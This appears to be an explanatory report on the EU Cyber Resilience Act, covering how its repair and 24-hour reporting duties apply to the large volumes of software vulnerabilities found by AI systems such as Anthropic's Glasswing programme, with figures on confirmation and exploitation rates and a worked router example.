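# The EU Cyber Resilience Act and vulnerabilities discovered by AI

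## What the Cyber Resilience Act requires, of whom and from when

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for connected products. It covers most hardware and software that a business supplies in the EU and that can exchange data with a device or network, from routers and baby monitors to operating systems and phone apps. The companies that make these products must design them securely and keep fixing security flaws for years after the sale. Since 11 September 2026, they must also tell the authorities when attackers are already using a flaw.

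Legislators settled the Act's text in October 2024. AI systems now find software flaws by the hundred, and what the Act requires a company to do about each one depends on whether the company knows of it and whether attackers have used it. A flaw that nobody has noticed creates no duty to repair or report, though the company must test for such flaws. From December 2027, a company must deal with any flaw it knows of, and it may not bring a product to market with a known flaw that attackers could realistically use. A company that learns attackers have used a flaw must warn the authorities within 24 hours.

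### Products and actors

The Act applies to "products with digital elements". Article 3(1) defines such a product as software or hardware together with the remote data processing it depends on, and includes components sold separately. Article 2(1) adds that the product's intended or reasonably foreseeable use must involve a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. A free product can qualify if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. The Act excludes medical devices, cars, certified aviation products and marine equipment because other EU laws cover them. It also excludes products developed exclusively for defence or national security.

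Under the European Commission's reading, as summarised in the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software is a product if users download or install it and run it on their own systems. Software that runs on the provider's servers and that users only access remotely normally is not. A photo editor for a laptop is therefore covered by the Act, while the same editor offered only as a website is a service. Recital 12 of the Act leaves such services to the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's law on the security of important organisations and their networks.

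Many products have a part on each side of this line. Under Article 3(2), the remote part belongs to the product if the manufacturer developed it, or had it developed under its responsibility, and if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. For example, a router's owner may be able to change its settings from a phone through the manufacturer's cloud service. That service meets both conditions, so a flaw that an AI system finds there is legally a flaw in the router. The manufacturer's marketing website does not meet these conditions. Nor, on the Commission's reading, do internal systems such as the servers that distribute security updates. But if an attacker plants malicious code in the update channel, that is a "severe incident", which the manufacturer must report just as it reports an exploited flaw.

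Five actors do most of the work:

- The manufacturer is whoever makes a product with digital elements, or has it made, and markets it under their own name or trademark, paid or free. A company that puts its logo on a router from somebody else's factory is the manufacturer of that router.
- An open-source software steward is an organisation, such as certain foundations, that is not a manufacturer but gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use, and it has much lighter duties.
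- A CSIRT is a computer security incident response team, and the national one that a Member State designates as coordinator receives the manufacturers' reports.
- ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, receives the same reports and runs the Single Reporting Platform, the website through which manufacturers file them.
- A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks compliance and can order corrections, take products off the market or impose fines.

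These rules also apply to manufacturers without an office in the EU. Article 14(7) specifies which country's CSIRT they must report to.

### One vulnerability from discovery to exploitation

A hypothetical manufacturer of home routers receives 1,000 AI-generated findings on one of its models in a month. A finding is a possible flaw that someone has reported or recorded but nobody has confirmed.

One of the 1,000 comes from an outside researcher whose AI system read through the router's software. It concerns the settings page. Whatever a user types into the network name field seems to go straight to the operating system, so a carefully chosen name might run as a command.

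An engineer at the invented company tries this with a harmless command, and the router executes it. The finding is now a vulnerability, a confirmed weakness that an attacker could exploit. If another part of the program had stripped out the dangerous characters first, the report would have been a false alarm. False alarms still take up engineers' time, but manufacturers cannot ignore unconfirmed reports altogether, because Article 13(8) of the Act requires them to have procedures for processing "potential vulnerabilities" reported from inside or outside the company.

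So far only the researcher and the company know about the flaw. The researcher has followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling the maker of a flawed product first and publishing only once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The Act requires manufacturers to have a policy for this and to provide a contact address for reports (Annex I, Part II, points 5 and 6), so that they can diagnose and repair a flaw before anyone else learns the details (Recital 76). It does not require researchers to wait before publishing.

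Next the vulnerability gets a CVE identifier, the standard public number for a known vulnerability. This lets the company, its customers and the makers of security tools know that they are talking about the same flaw, which matters more when several AI systems find it independently. The company then writes a fix and releases it as a security update. The Act requires the update to be free for ordinary customers and, where technically feasible, separate from updates that add features.

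Once a fix is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the vulnerability and its severity, identify the affected products and explain what users should do (Annex I, Part II, point 4). The same point allows the manufacturer, in justified cases, to delay publication until users have had the chance to install the update. This exception makes sense because a published fix helps attackers, who can compare the old software with the new and see what changed.

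In the invented case, some owners never install the update, and a few weeks later a criminal group uses the flaw to take over their routers. Once the company has reliable evidence of this, the flaw counts as an actively exploited vulnerability and the company must report it. In real cases, attackers may find a flaw before anyone else does, and the manufacturer then learns of it from the attack.

### The three thresholds

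The Act defines three terms in Article 3, and a different duty hangs on each.

| Term | Definition | Duty it triggers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, Art. 3(40) | A weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit | Document it and remedy it without delay, in relation to the risk (Art. 13(8); Annex I, Part II, points 1 and 2) | 11 December 2027 |
| Exploitable vulnerability, Art. 3(41) | A vulnerability that an adversary could use effectively under practical operational conditions | If it is known, do not bring the product to market with it (Annex I, Part I, point 2(a)) | 11 December 2027 |
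| Actively exploited vulnerability, Art. 3(42) | A vulnerability for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission | Warn the CSIRT and ENISA within 24 hours and give them more detail before 72 hours have passed; once a fix or mitigation is available, file a final report no more than 14 days later; inform affected users (Art. 14(1), (2) and (8)) | 11 September 2026 |

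The duties add up. From December 2027 a manufacturer that reports an actively exploited vulnerability must also repair it, as it must any other.

The definitions of "vulnerability" and "exploitable vulnerability" differ little, since a vulnerability must already be a flaw that a threat can exploit. Article 3(41) adds that exploiting it must be practical. Suppose the invented router has a second flaw, which an attacker can use only by opening the case and attaching wires to the circuit board. That flaw is a vulnerability, but whether it is exploitable may depend on where the router stands, because the attack is far-fetched in a private flat and much less so in a hotel corridor. For the flaw in the settings page, the router's location does not matter if anyone on the Wi-Fi network can reach the page.

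The ban on bringing a product to market also depends on the word "known", which none of the 51 definitions in Article 3 explains. This would hardly matter with a handful of reports a year, but it becomes one of the harder points in the Act when an inbox holds 1,000 findings, some of them correct and most unread.

Manufacturers must report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. What AI systems usually produce falls far short of that threshold. A researcher who proves a flaw on their own router has not shown that anyone exploited it maliciously, and recital 68 says manufacturers should not have to notify flaws that people discover through good-faith testing. The invented company could confirm several hundred of its 1,000 findings and not have to report any of them.

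### A duty to run a process

Article 6 sets two conditions for selling a product in the EU. The product must meet the security requirements in Part I of Annex I, and the manufacturer's processes must meet the vulnerability-handling requirements in Part II. Part I requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity based on the risks, and recital 2 refers to products reaching the market with fewer vulnerabilities, so neither condition requires a flawless product.

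Most of what the Act requires is therefore a sequence of work:

1. Before the sale, the manufacturer assesses the product's cybersecurity risks, documents the assessment and designs the product accordingly (Article 13(2) and (3)).
2. It checks the components it takes from others, and draws up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what is inside the product.
3. It tests the product regularly, records the vulnerabilities it becomes aware of and updates the risk assessment where necessary.
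4. It remedies vulnerabilities and distributes security updates throughout the support period.

The support period is the time during which the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities. Article 13(8) sets it at five years or more, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Recital 60 names routers among the products that often stay in use for longer, so the invented company should plan to handle findings for more than five years.

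A newly discovered vulnerability therefore does not by itself show that a manufacturer broke the law. According to Orrick, the Commission accepts in its guidance that nobody can eliminate cybersecurity risk entirely. But under the guidance, a manufacturer cannot use its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs to justify the risk that remains. If no available measure reduces the risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design or purpose.

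Under this approach, the number of vulnerabilities AI finds does not by itself count against a company, and the phrase "in relation to the risks" lets the company repair the dangerous ones first. But its process must still handle every finding and keep up as more arrive. Annex I requires remedies "without delay" and gives no number of days, so a manufacturer with a backlog of several hundred minor vulnerabilities cannot tell from the text whether it complies.

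The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is an exception to this approach, because it concerns the state of the product when it reaches the market rather than the quality of the work behind it. Article 13(21) also goes beyond procedure. A manufacturer with reason to believe its product does not conform must immediately correct it, or withdraw or recall it as appropriate.

### Dates, and the status of the guidance

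The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its provisions apply in stages under Article 71. The rules on the bodies that certify products apply from 11 June 2026, the reporting duties in Article 14 from 11 September 2026, and everything else from 11 December 2027.

Article 69(3) extends the reporting duties to every product in scope that was on the market before 11 December 2027, so they cover a 2019 router that criminals are now breaking into. Article 69(2) exempts these older products from the rest of the Act unless they are substantially modified after that date, meaning changed in a way that affects their compliance or intended purpose. An ordinary security update normally is not a substantial modification.

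This leaves a fifteen-month interval, now under way, in which a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must warn the authorities and inform affected users, but the Act does not yet oblige it to produce a fix. The final report is due only after a fix or another mitigating measure is available, although the CSIRT may ask for an intermediate report before then. Products that stay exempt under Article 69(2) never become subject to the duty to fix.

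The December 2027 date also applies differently to hardware and standalone software. Under Recital 38, the requirements apply to each individual unit of hardware when it is placed on the market. Two identical routers of the invented model could thus come under different rules because one reached the market in November 2027 and the other in January 2028, though the company would presumably write one update for both. For standalone software, the Commission treats a version as placed on the market when it is first supplied, and later downloads of the same version do not change that date.

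That last point comes from the Commission's guidance, not from the Act. Article 26 obliges the Commission to publish guidance, and it did so on 27 July 2026, as document C(2026) 5252, after a draft in March 2026 and a public consultation. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, points out that the guidance changes no obligation or date. It is also not binding, but the law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that market surveillance authorities and certification bodies can be expected to look to it for a consistent reading. A manufacturer that follows it therefore has a good argument to put to an authority, though a court could read the Act differently. The guidance covers only the provisions that have raised questions of interpretation, and the Commission has indicated that more guidance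 may follow, including on how the Act fits together with the EU's AI Act.

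## How many vulnerabilities AI systems find, and how many are real

The burden the Act places on a manufacturer depends on how many findings it receives, how many of them are real vulnerabilities, and how many of those vulnerabilities attackers exploit. AI has multiplied the number of findings. Data on how many are real and how many are exploited are scarcer, and most come from companies that sell AI models or vulnerability data.

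### How an AI system searches code

Older scanning tools search a program for known bad patterns or feed it unusual input until it crashes. An AI system can read the code. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a product in which Claude, the company's AI model, works out how parts of a program interact across files and traces data through them. In the invented router, such a system would trace the network name from the settings page to the operating system and notice that no step checks it.

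AI systems can find flaws that other tools miss. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that many other programs build on. Automated tests had run the line of code containing the flaw five million times without exposing it.

An AI system's findings may be wrong, so somebody has to confirm them. The model can first check its own results by trying to prove or disprove each one, as Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes. A person then reproduces the problem, judges whether it is a real flaw and how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists, and writes a report for the software's maintainers. This human work takes hours or days, and AI has sped it up far less than the search.

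### Project Glasswing

The largest public set of figures comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. It gives organisations that maintain important software access to the company's strongest models for finding flaws, beginning with Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. The partners search software they build or maintain. Separately, Anthropic scans open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

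The partners' results are by far the larger of the two sets and are harder to check. Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), credited about 50 partners with finding more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July, plus 5,500 from its own open-source scanning, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). About a quarter of these, more than 33,000, were rated high or critical.

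Anthropic took these numbers from a survey that only some of the partners answered, and it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate depends on assumptions about the partners who did not answer, and the most enthusiastic users may have been the most likely to reply. Nobody outside the project can recount the flaws either. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own software and quietly patches never appear in Anthropic's public record.

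That record covers the open-source scanning and is much more informative. Anthropic (2026) publishes the counts on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard to a security mailing list when it opened in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic calls each entry a candidate, meaning any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, counted before anyone has checked it. A candidate would be close to a finding in the Act's vocabulary.

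| Anthropic's open-source scanning | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Share of reviewed candidates confirmed as real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had passed 1,862 reviewed findings on to maintainers, who control a project's development. It had sent them another 3,225 without outside review, in some cases at their request. Many confirmed flaws were still unreported because nobody had the capacity to report them. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

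### What the 94.2% measures

The 94% confirmation rate applies only to the candidates the firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total. These are not a random sample, because Anthropic puts the apparently serious ones first. Manufacturers therefore cannot infer from the rate how many of the other 31,590 candidates are real.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines true positives broadly, including bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer declines to fix. A maintainer may decline because the bug is outside what the project tries to defend against, or because users can hardly ever reach the affected code. Article 3(40) of the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so some of the 6,009 findings may not be vulnerabilities in the legal sense.

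Anthropic also had to correct its totals for duplicates in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in the ledger, the itemised list behind the dashboard. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, doubts that the confirmation rate could have risen while so many entries dropped out. The rate could have risen anyway, because it does not subtract duplicates. VulnCheck's other main charge, that only 217 flaws had been fixed, is weaker. Cornelißen shows that 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed", whereas Anthropic knows of 629 released patches.

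Maintainers judged the findings more harshly than the firms did, at least in one well-documented case. Mythos marked five findings as confirmed in curl, a data-transfer tool that a very large number of products contain, but only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was a bug without security consequences, according to VulnCheck. A later batch came through OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, which sends findings that no human has checked to projects that ask for them. Of 34 published reports, curl rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had nine still to assess. The share of real vulnerabilities among the 34 will therefore be between 18% and 44%.

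Curl's results alone can't establish the general rate. Specialists have reviewed its code for many years, and when few real flaws remain, false alarms make up a larger share of a scanner's findings. The hypothetical router's software has probably had much less scrutiny, so more of its 1,000 findings might be real. Still, the gap between 94% and 44% at best is too wide to be explained by the scrutiny curl has had. Human review before reporting probably accounts for much of it. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI search for flaws in open-source software, checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of those 120 reports.

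Claude's severity ratings are less accurate than its claims that a flaw exists. In the May figures, it had rated 6,202 open-source candidates as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, assessed 1,752 of these and found 1,587 to be real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094, or 62.4% of those assessed. VulnCheck cites, and Cornelißen repeats, another comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. With so many findings rated high or critical, Claude's ratings would give a manufacturer little help in deciding which reports to handle first.

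### Firefox and the AI Cyber Challenge

Two other cases avoid some of these difficulties. In the first, Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, confirmed and fixed the flaws itself. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Mythos, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox within two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, Firefox 150.

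Mozilla repaired all 271 flaws, so there is little reason to doubt that they were real. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compared them with the roughly 73 high-severity flaws that Mozilla addressed in 2025 and called the result nearly four times the annual figure. But the 271 are not limited to high-severity flaws, so the true ratio is smaller. Mozilla noted that the model had found nothing that an elite human researcher could not have found with enough time. If so, the model found familiar kinds of flaws and brought forward, into one release, work that might otherwise have been spread over years. How long the increase lasts depends on how many old flaws are left in the code, which nobody knows.

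In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the organisers planted artificial flaws in real software for competitors' automated systems to find, so the number of flaws to find was known, unlike in Glasswing. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that the systems identified 86% of the planted flaws in the August 2025 final. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws in 54 million lines of code, at roughly $152 a task.

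The 86% figure is a rare measure of how much AI systems miss, though planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. The average task cost $152, but most tasks did not uncover a new real flaw, so each one found cost more than that. The cost was still small compared with a specialist's wages. In the final, the systems found one previously unknown real flaw for every three million lines of code.

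These results are already old by the standards of the field. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models' success rate on CyberGym, an academic benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Mayoral-Vilches notes that even a benchmark run with a success rate of about 20% found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

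### What reaches a manufacturer, and the public record

The figures so far come mainly from people looking for flaws. A July paper, *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (ENISA, 2026), describes the effect on an organisation that has to handle them. An industry representative told the agency that outsiders used to send their organisation a few hundred suspected flaws in a typical year. The organisation went from about 80 CVE identifiers in the first quarter of 2025 to close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day once it used tools based on the most advanced AI models.

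The account is anonymous, and its last figure, 500 a day, needs careful interpretation. If it meant CVE identifiers, it would come to some 180,000 a year, whereas VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVEs worldwide between January and 9 November 2026. The 500 a day must therefore be either unconfirmed findings or a short burst after the organisation first ran the tools on its existing code. The rise from 80 to 500 in a quarter, itself about sixfold, is easier to accept. Industry contacts also told ENISA that AI reports had improved markedly in recent months, so a growing share of the extra reports warrants a response.

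The total number of CVEs has also risen fast. FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, had forecast more than 50,000 for 2026, and the count was nearly double that with seven weeks of the year left. It is hard to establish how much of the growth comes from AI, because a CVE record need not mention the tool that found the flaw. In April VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers and one that it could tie explicitly to Glasswing. Those counts were a poor test of Anthropic's claims, because they came a week after Glasswing's launch, when nearly all the findings were still confidential. By 9 November VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total.

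Thousands of initial findings are compatible with a few hundred public identifiers, but the delay means that outsiders see the evidence months late and must rely on trust until then. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects to this reliance on trust. He also rejects the common view that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, though the evidence on that is mixed. Resilient Cyber reported in April that the code-scanning company Semgrep had tested five other models on flaws that Mythos had found. None of them found the flaws without very revealing hints, but they did so reliably when given a precise description of the flaw.

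It matters more to a manufacturer whether several models will find the same flaw, since criminals will have some of those models. In November Anthropic reported that this was happening more often and cut the time it gives manufacturers before it publishes a flaw (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). For reports from 1 January 2027, that time falls from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, and the new limits do not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed.

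### How many of them attackers use

Attackers are known to have exploited two (0.45%) of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. One was in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server. The number was also two in late September, when the list had 300 CVEs.

The 0.45% figure may understate the danger. VulnCheck can record only attacks that somebody has noticed and made public. Many of the 442 flaws are recent, and attackers may still exploit them. More importantly, defenders found and reported all of these flaws. A criminal group that finds flaws with a similar model won't report them, so they enter the record only after an attack. The figure is therefore a fair first guess at how often attackers exploit flaws that are reported to manufacturers, but it doesn't show how often they exploit flaws they find themselves.

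Statistics on the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation look far more alarming. Mayoral-Vilches cites a collection of 3,549 CVEs matched with exploits, from ten sources. The median delay was 771 days in 2018, 68 days in 2021, 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The share of flaws with an exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%.

The collection contains only flaws with a known exploit, and the great majority of flaws have none. The median of zero therefore means that when a flaw does get an exploit, the exploit now usually exists by the time the flaw becomes public. It does not mean that attackers exploit the typical new vulnerability on the day of disclosure. The data probably also exaggerate the fall. If the collection sorts flaws by year of disclosure, it can include a flaw from 2025 only if it was exploited quickly, because any slower exploitation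 has yet to happen. The rise in exploits at or before disclosure is probably exaggerated for the same reason. Even so, the decline began well before 2025, and this effect cannot easily explain a drop from 771 days to 5.3 in five years. The decline also began years before models such as Mythos existed, so AI cannot be the whole cause.

### From findings to exploited flaws

Findings need to be counted properly before anyone computes a ratio. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) proposes that a vulnerability should count as identified only once somebody has confirmed it, removed duplicates and established which release of the product it affects. Otherwise, duplicates would make a company that ran five overlapping scanners look worse than a company that ran one good scanner. Suppose the invented router manufacturer has already removed the duplicates and still has 1,000 findings.

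If those findings are real as often as the ones outside firms reviewed for Anthropic, about 940 are real. If they are real only as often as curl's batch of unreviewed reports, between about 180 and 440 are. Applying the 0.45% rate to these figures gives roughly one to four flaws that attackers are known to use. None of these rates came from routers, and the 0.45% rate is based on only two cases, so the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

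| | As in the firms' reviews | As in curl's unreviewed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real flaws | about 940 | about 180 to 440 |
| Known to be exploited, at 0.45% | about 4 | about 1 or 2 |

Under the Act, a company would have to assess and repair hundreds of flaws for roughly every one it must report within 24 hours. The estimate leaves out flaws that attackers find first, which the company would also have to report.

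## Deciding whether a vulnerability must be reported

The invented router company may need months to confirm its 1,000 findings and repair the flaws, but it has to find out much sooner whether attackers have already used any of the flaws, because a 24-hour reporting deadline may be running. Article 14(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to report every actively exploited vulnerability in its product that it becomes aware of, regardless of severity. The company must therefore report a minor flaw if it learns that one criminal has used it on one customer's router, but not a disastrous flaw that nobody has attacked, even if it leaves that flaw unfixed.

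### The definition, part by part

Under Article 3(42), a vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Article 14(1) requires a manufacturer to report such a vulnerability only if it is in the manufacturer's own product.

The Act doesn't define reliable evidence, but the European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* give examples of how a manufacturer might obtain it. A customer may report unusual activity, a security firm may publish an analysis of an attack, or the manufacturer's own honeypot, a decoy that lures attackers away from real targets, may record an attack. Each example involves something that happened on an actual system, whereas an AI system's analysis of source code, however convincing, only shows what could happen. The evidence need not identify the attacker, because the manufacturer's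 final report has to describe the attacker only if the manufacturer has that information (Article 14(2)(c)).

The attacker must also have succeeded. Article 3(42) uses the words "has exploited", and recital 68 refers to a security breach that resulted from the use of the flaw. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), an academic analysis of the Act's reporting rules, compares the EU's term with the US term "known exploited vulnerabilities". The US term is broader because CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that keeps the official catalogue of these vulnerabilities, also counts failed attempts at exploitation.

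The Act does not define "malicious actor" either, but recital 68 helps show who is not one. It states that manufacturers should not have to report a flaw discovered without malicious intent, through good-faith testing, investigation, correction or disclosure that promotes the security or safety of the system's owner and its users. The recital does not distinguish between human and machine discovery, so it covers the company's own AI scan as well as an outside researcher's AI-assisted report. A recital only guides interpretation and cannot create an exemption by itself, but an exemption is hardly needed here because a good-faith tester is not a malicious actor.

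The exclusion depends on how the flaw has been used as well as on who reports it. If an honest researcher finds a vulnerability that criminals have already been using, the manufacturer must report it as soon as it has reliable evidence of that use. The Commission's FAQs give two examples of flaws that manufacturers need not report: one that ethical hackers submit for a reward through a bug-bounty programme, and one that a test laboratory finds while working for the manufacturer. Both examples assume that there is no evidence of earlier malicious exploitation.

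The permission must come from the owner of the attacked system, who is normally the customer. If a hotel hires security testers and they break into its Wi-Fi through the invented router, the company has nothing to report because the hotel agreed to it. The same is true if a criminal buys one of the routers and practises on it at home, because the criminal, though malicious, owns the system. Once the criminal uses the technique on a neighbour's router, the attack meets every part of the definition.

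### When a manufacturer becomes aware

The 24 hours run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the active exploitation. The Act doesn't define this moment, but the European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* (March 2026) proposes a test. A manufacturer that notices a suspicious event, or hears of one from a customer, an authority, a journalist or anyone else, must assess it immediately. It becomes aware when, after this initial assessment, it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The final guidance of July kept this test, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026).

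Suppose a customer of the invented company writes at 9 a.m. on a Monday that the router is behaving strangely, and attaches its log. An engineer opens the message at 11 a.m. and by 4 p.m. has found an unfamiliar command in the log, traced it to the network name field and reproduced the effect on a test router. The customer denies having entered the command. The company is now reasonably certain that the vulnerability has been exploited, and its early warning is due by 4 p.m. on Tuesday. If the customer's message alone had made the company aware, the warning would have been due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

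A customer complaint starts the 24-hour deadline immediately only if it is clear enough to give the manufacturer reasonable certainty. A vague complaint starts the assessment, but not yet the deadline. Law firms sometimes put this more strictly. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns manufacturers that a customer complaint or a media report can start the clock, though it also dates the deadlines from the point of reasonable certainty.

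The company can be reasonably certain without knowing how many routers the attackers have reached or who they are, and without having a fix. The Commission points out in the draft that manufacturers update their notifications as the investigation advances, so waiting for a complete picture before sending the first warning is a mistake. The Commission aligned the test with the ones for incident reports under the NIS 2 Directive and for personal data breaches under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, so a company with a procedure for data breaches will recognise it.

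The Commission does not specify how long the assessment may take. It asks for prompt action, particularly where the vulnerability may pose a significant risk. An engineer who starts assessing a message about a vulnerability on Monday and reaches certainty on Thursday may have done nothing wrong. If the engineer did not open the message until Thursday, an authority could argue that the company should have been aware earlier. Article 14 gives that argument limited support, because its deadlines run from actual awareness and the instruction to assess immediately comes from non-binding guidance.

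In a dispute, the company would have to prove its own timeline. When ENISA's Single Reporting Platform opened in September, it had no field for the time a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to decide in advance who makes the assessment and to record each decision with its reasons, including decisions not to report. For the invented company, a dated note of what the engineer saw at four on Monday would be enough.

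### Eight cases

All eight cases below concern the invented router.

| Case | Must the company report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own AI scan finds a flaw | No | The scan shows a flaw and no attack |
| A stranger sends an AI-generated report of a flaw | No, unless it contains evidence of an attack | Good-faith discovery is outside mandatory reporting, but the company has to read the report to know what it contains |
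| A laboratory builds a working exploit and runs it on its own router | No | There is no malicious actor, and the owner agreed |
| Attackers exploit a flaw in an open-source component, but only in other companies' products | No, on the Commission's current reading | Nobody has exploited the flaw in the company's own product |
| A customer's log shows an intruder running commands through the settings page | Yes, once an initial assessment gives reasonable certainty | The log is evidence of a successful attack on the customer's system |
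| Automated probes try to use the flaw and fail | No | An attempt is not exploitation, though the company should check whether it succeeded elsewhere |
| The company knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting the flaw | No | The duty is not retroactive |
| Attackers exploit a flaw in a model the company no longer supports | Yes | The reporting duty outlasts the support period |

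A working exploit built in a laboratory shows that a flaw is a vulnerability, and perhaps an exploitable one, but the manufacturer does not have to report it until there is evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. A working exploit is sometimes mistaken for active exploitation because the terms are similar.

The component case is the least settled of the eight. Suppose the router contains an open-source library, and attackers are using a flaw in that library to break into another company's printers. If the router never runs the vulnerable code, nobody can exploit the flaw there, and the router company need not report it under either the Commission's FAQs or its guidance. If the router does run the code, the two documents differ. In version 1.2 of the FAQs, the Commission told manufacturers to report an actively exploited vulnerability that originates in a component, unless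 attackers cannot exploit it in the finished product. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the July guidance adds the condition that somebody has exploited the flaw in the manufacturer's own product.

The later reading is narrower than the wording of the Act. Article 3(42) refers to exploitation "in a system", which could be any system, including one with a printer in it. Read literally, this makes the library's flaw an actively exploited vulnerability as soon as attackers exploit it in the first printer, and every manufacturer whose product contains the flaw must report it. For a popular library, that would have produced hundreds of near-identical notifications, but it would also have shown the authorities which other products were exposed. Under recital 66, the purpose of reporting is to provide an adequate overview of exploited vulnerabilities. A manufacturer can reasonably follow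 the guidance, but a court might not. If the router manufacturer decides it need not report, it should at least check its customers' routers for signs of the same attack, and it may still report voluntarily.

An intrusion recorded in the customer's log may not involve a flaw in the product. An intruder who logged in with a password the customer had also used on another website has not exploited a vulnerability in the router. If every router shipped with the same password, an intruder who used it would probably have exploited a vulnerability, because recital 68 gives weaknesses in a product's identification and authentication functions as examples of what attackers exploit.

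Failed probes are too common on the internet for a router company to report each one, but they do show that somebody knows where the flaw is. The sensible response is to check whether the same probe worked on routers with older software, because one success makes the case reportable. Article 15 also allows anyone to report vulnerabilities, threats and near misses voluntarily, and Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering this when it is unclear how to classify an event. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), last updated on 15 October, says the platform will accept voluntary notifications only in a future phase. However, Article 15 lets a manufacturer notify either a CSIRT or ENISA, so the company could presumably contact one of them directly.

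ENISA explains that a manufacturer must report if it learns after 11 September 2026 that a vulnerability is being exploited, even if it had known of the vulnerability itself for years. If it already knew of the exploitation, it need not report. It seems to follow that a company which knew in August 2026 that criminals were taking over its routers has no duty to report when they take over more in December, because it has not become aware of anything new in the legal sense. This would be an odd result, and a cautious company would report anyway. To rely on the exception, the company would also have to show that it knew about the attacks in August, which it may be reluctant to do.

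The reporting duty also covers products that a manufacturer no longer supports, because it depends on what the manufacturer knows, and a company can learn of attacks on a router it stopped updating years ago. The Commission accepts in its FAQs that the manufacturer may be unable to investigate because the old tools no longer exist or the people who knew the code have left. It must still notify the authorities and inform affected users. However, Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Act does not oblige the company to search its old products for signs of attack.

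### When the attacker is an AI system under test

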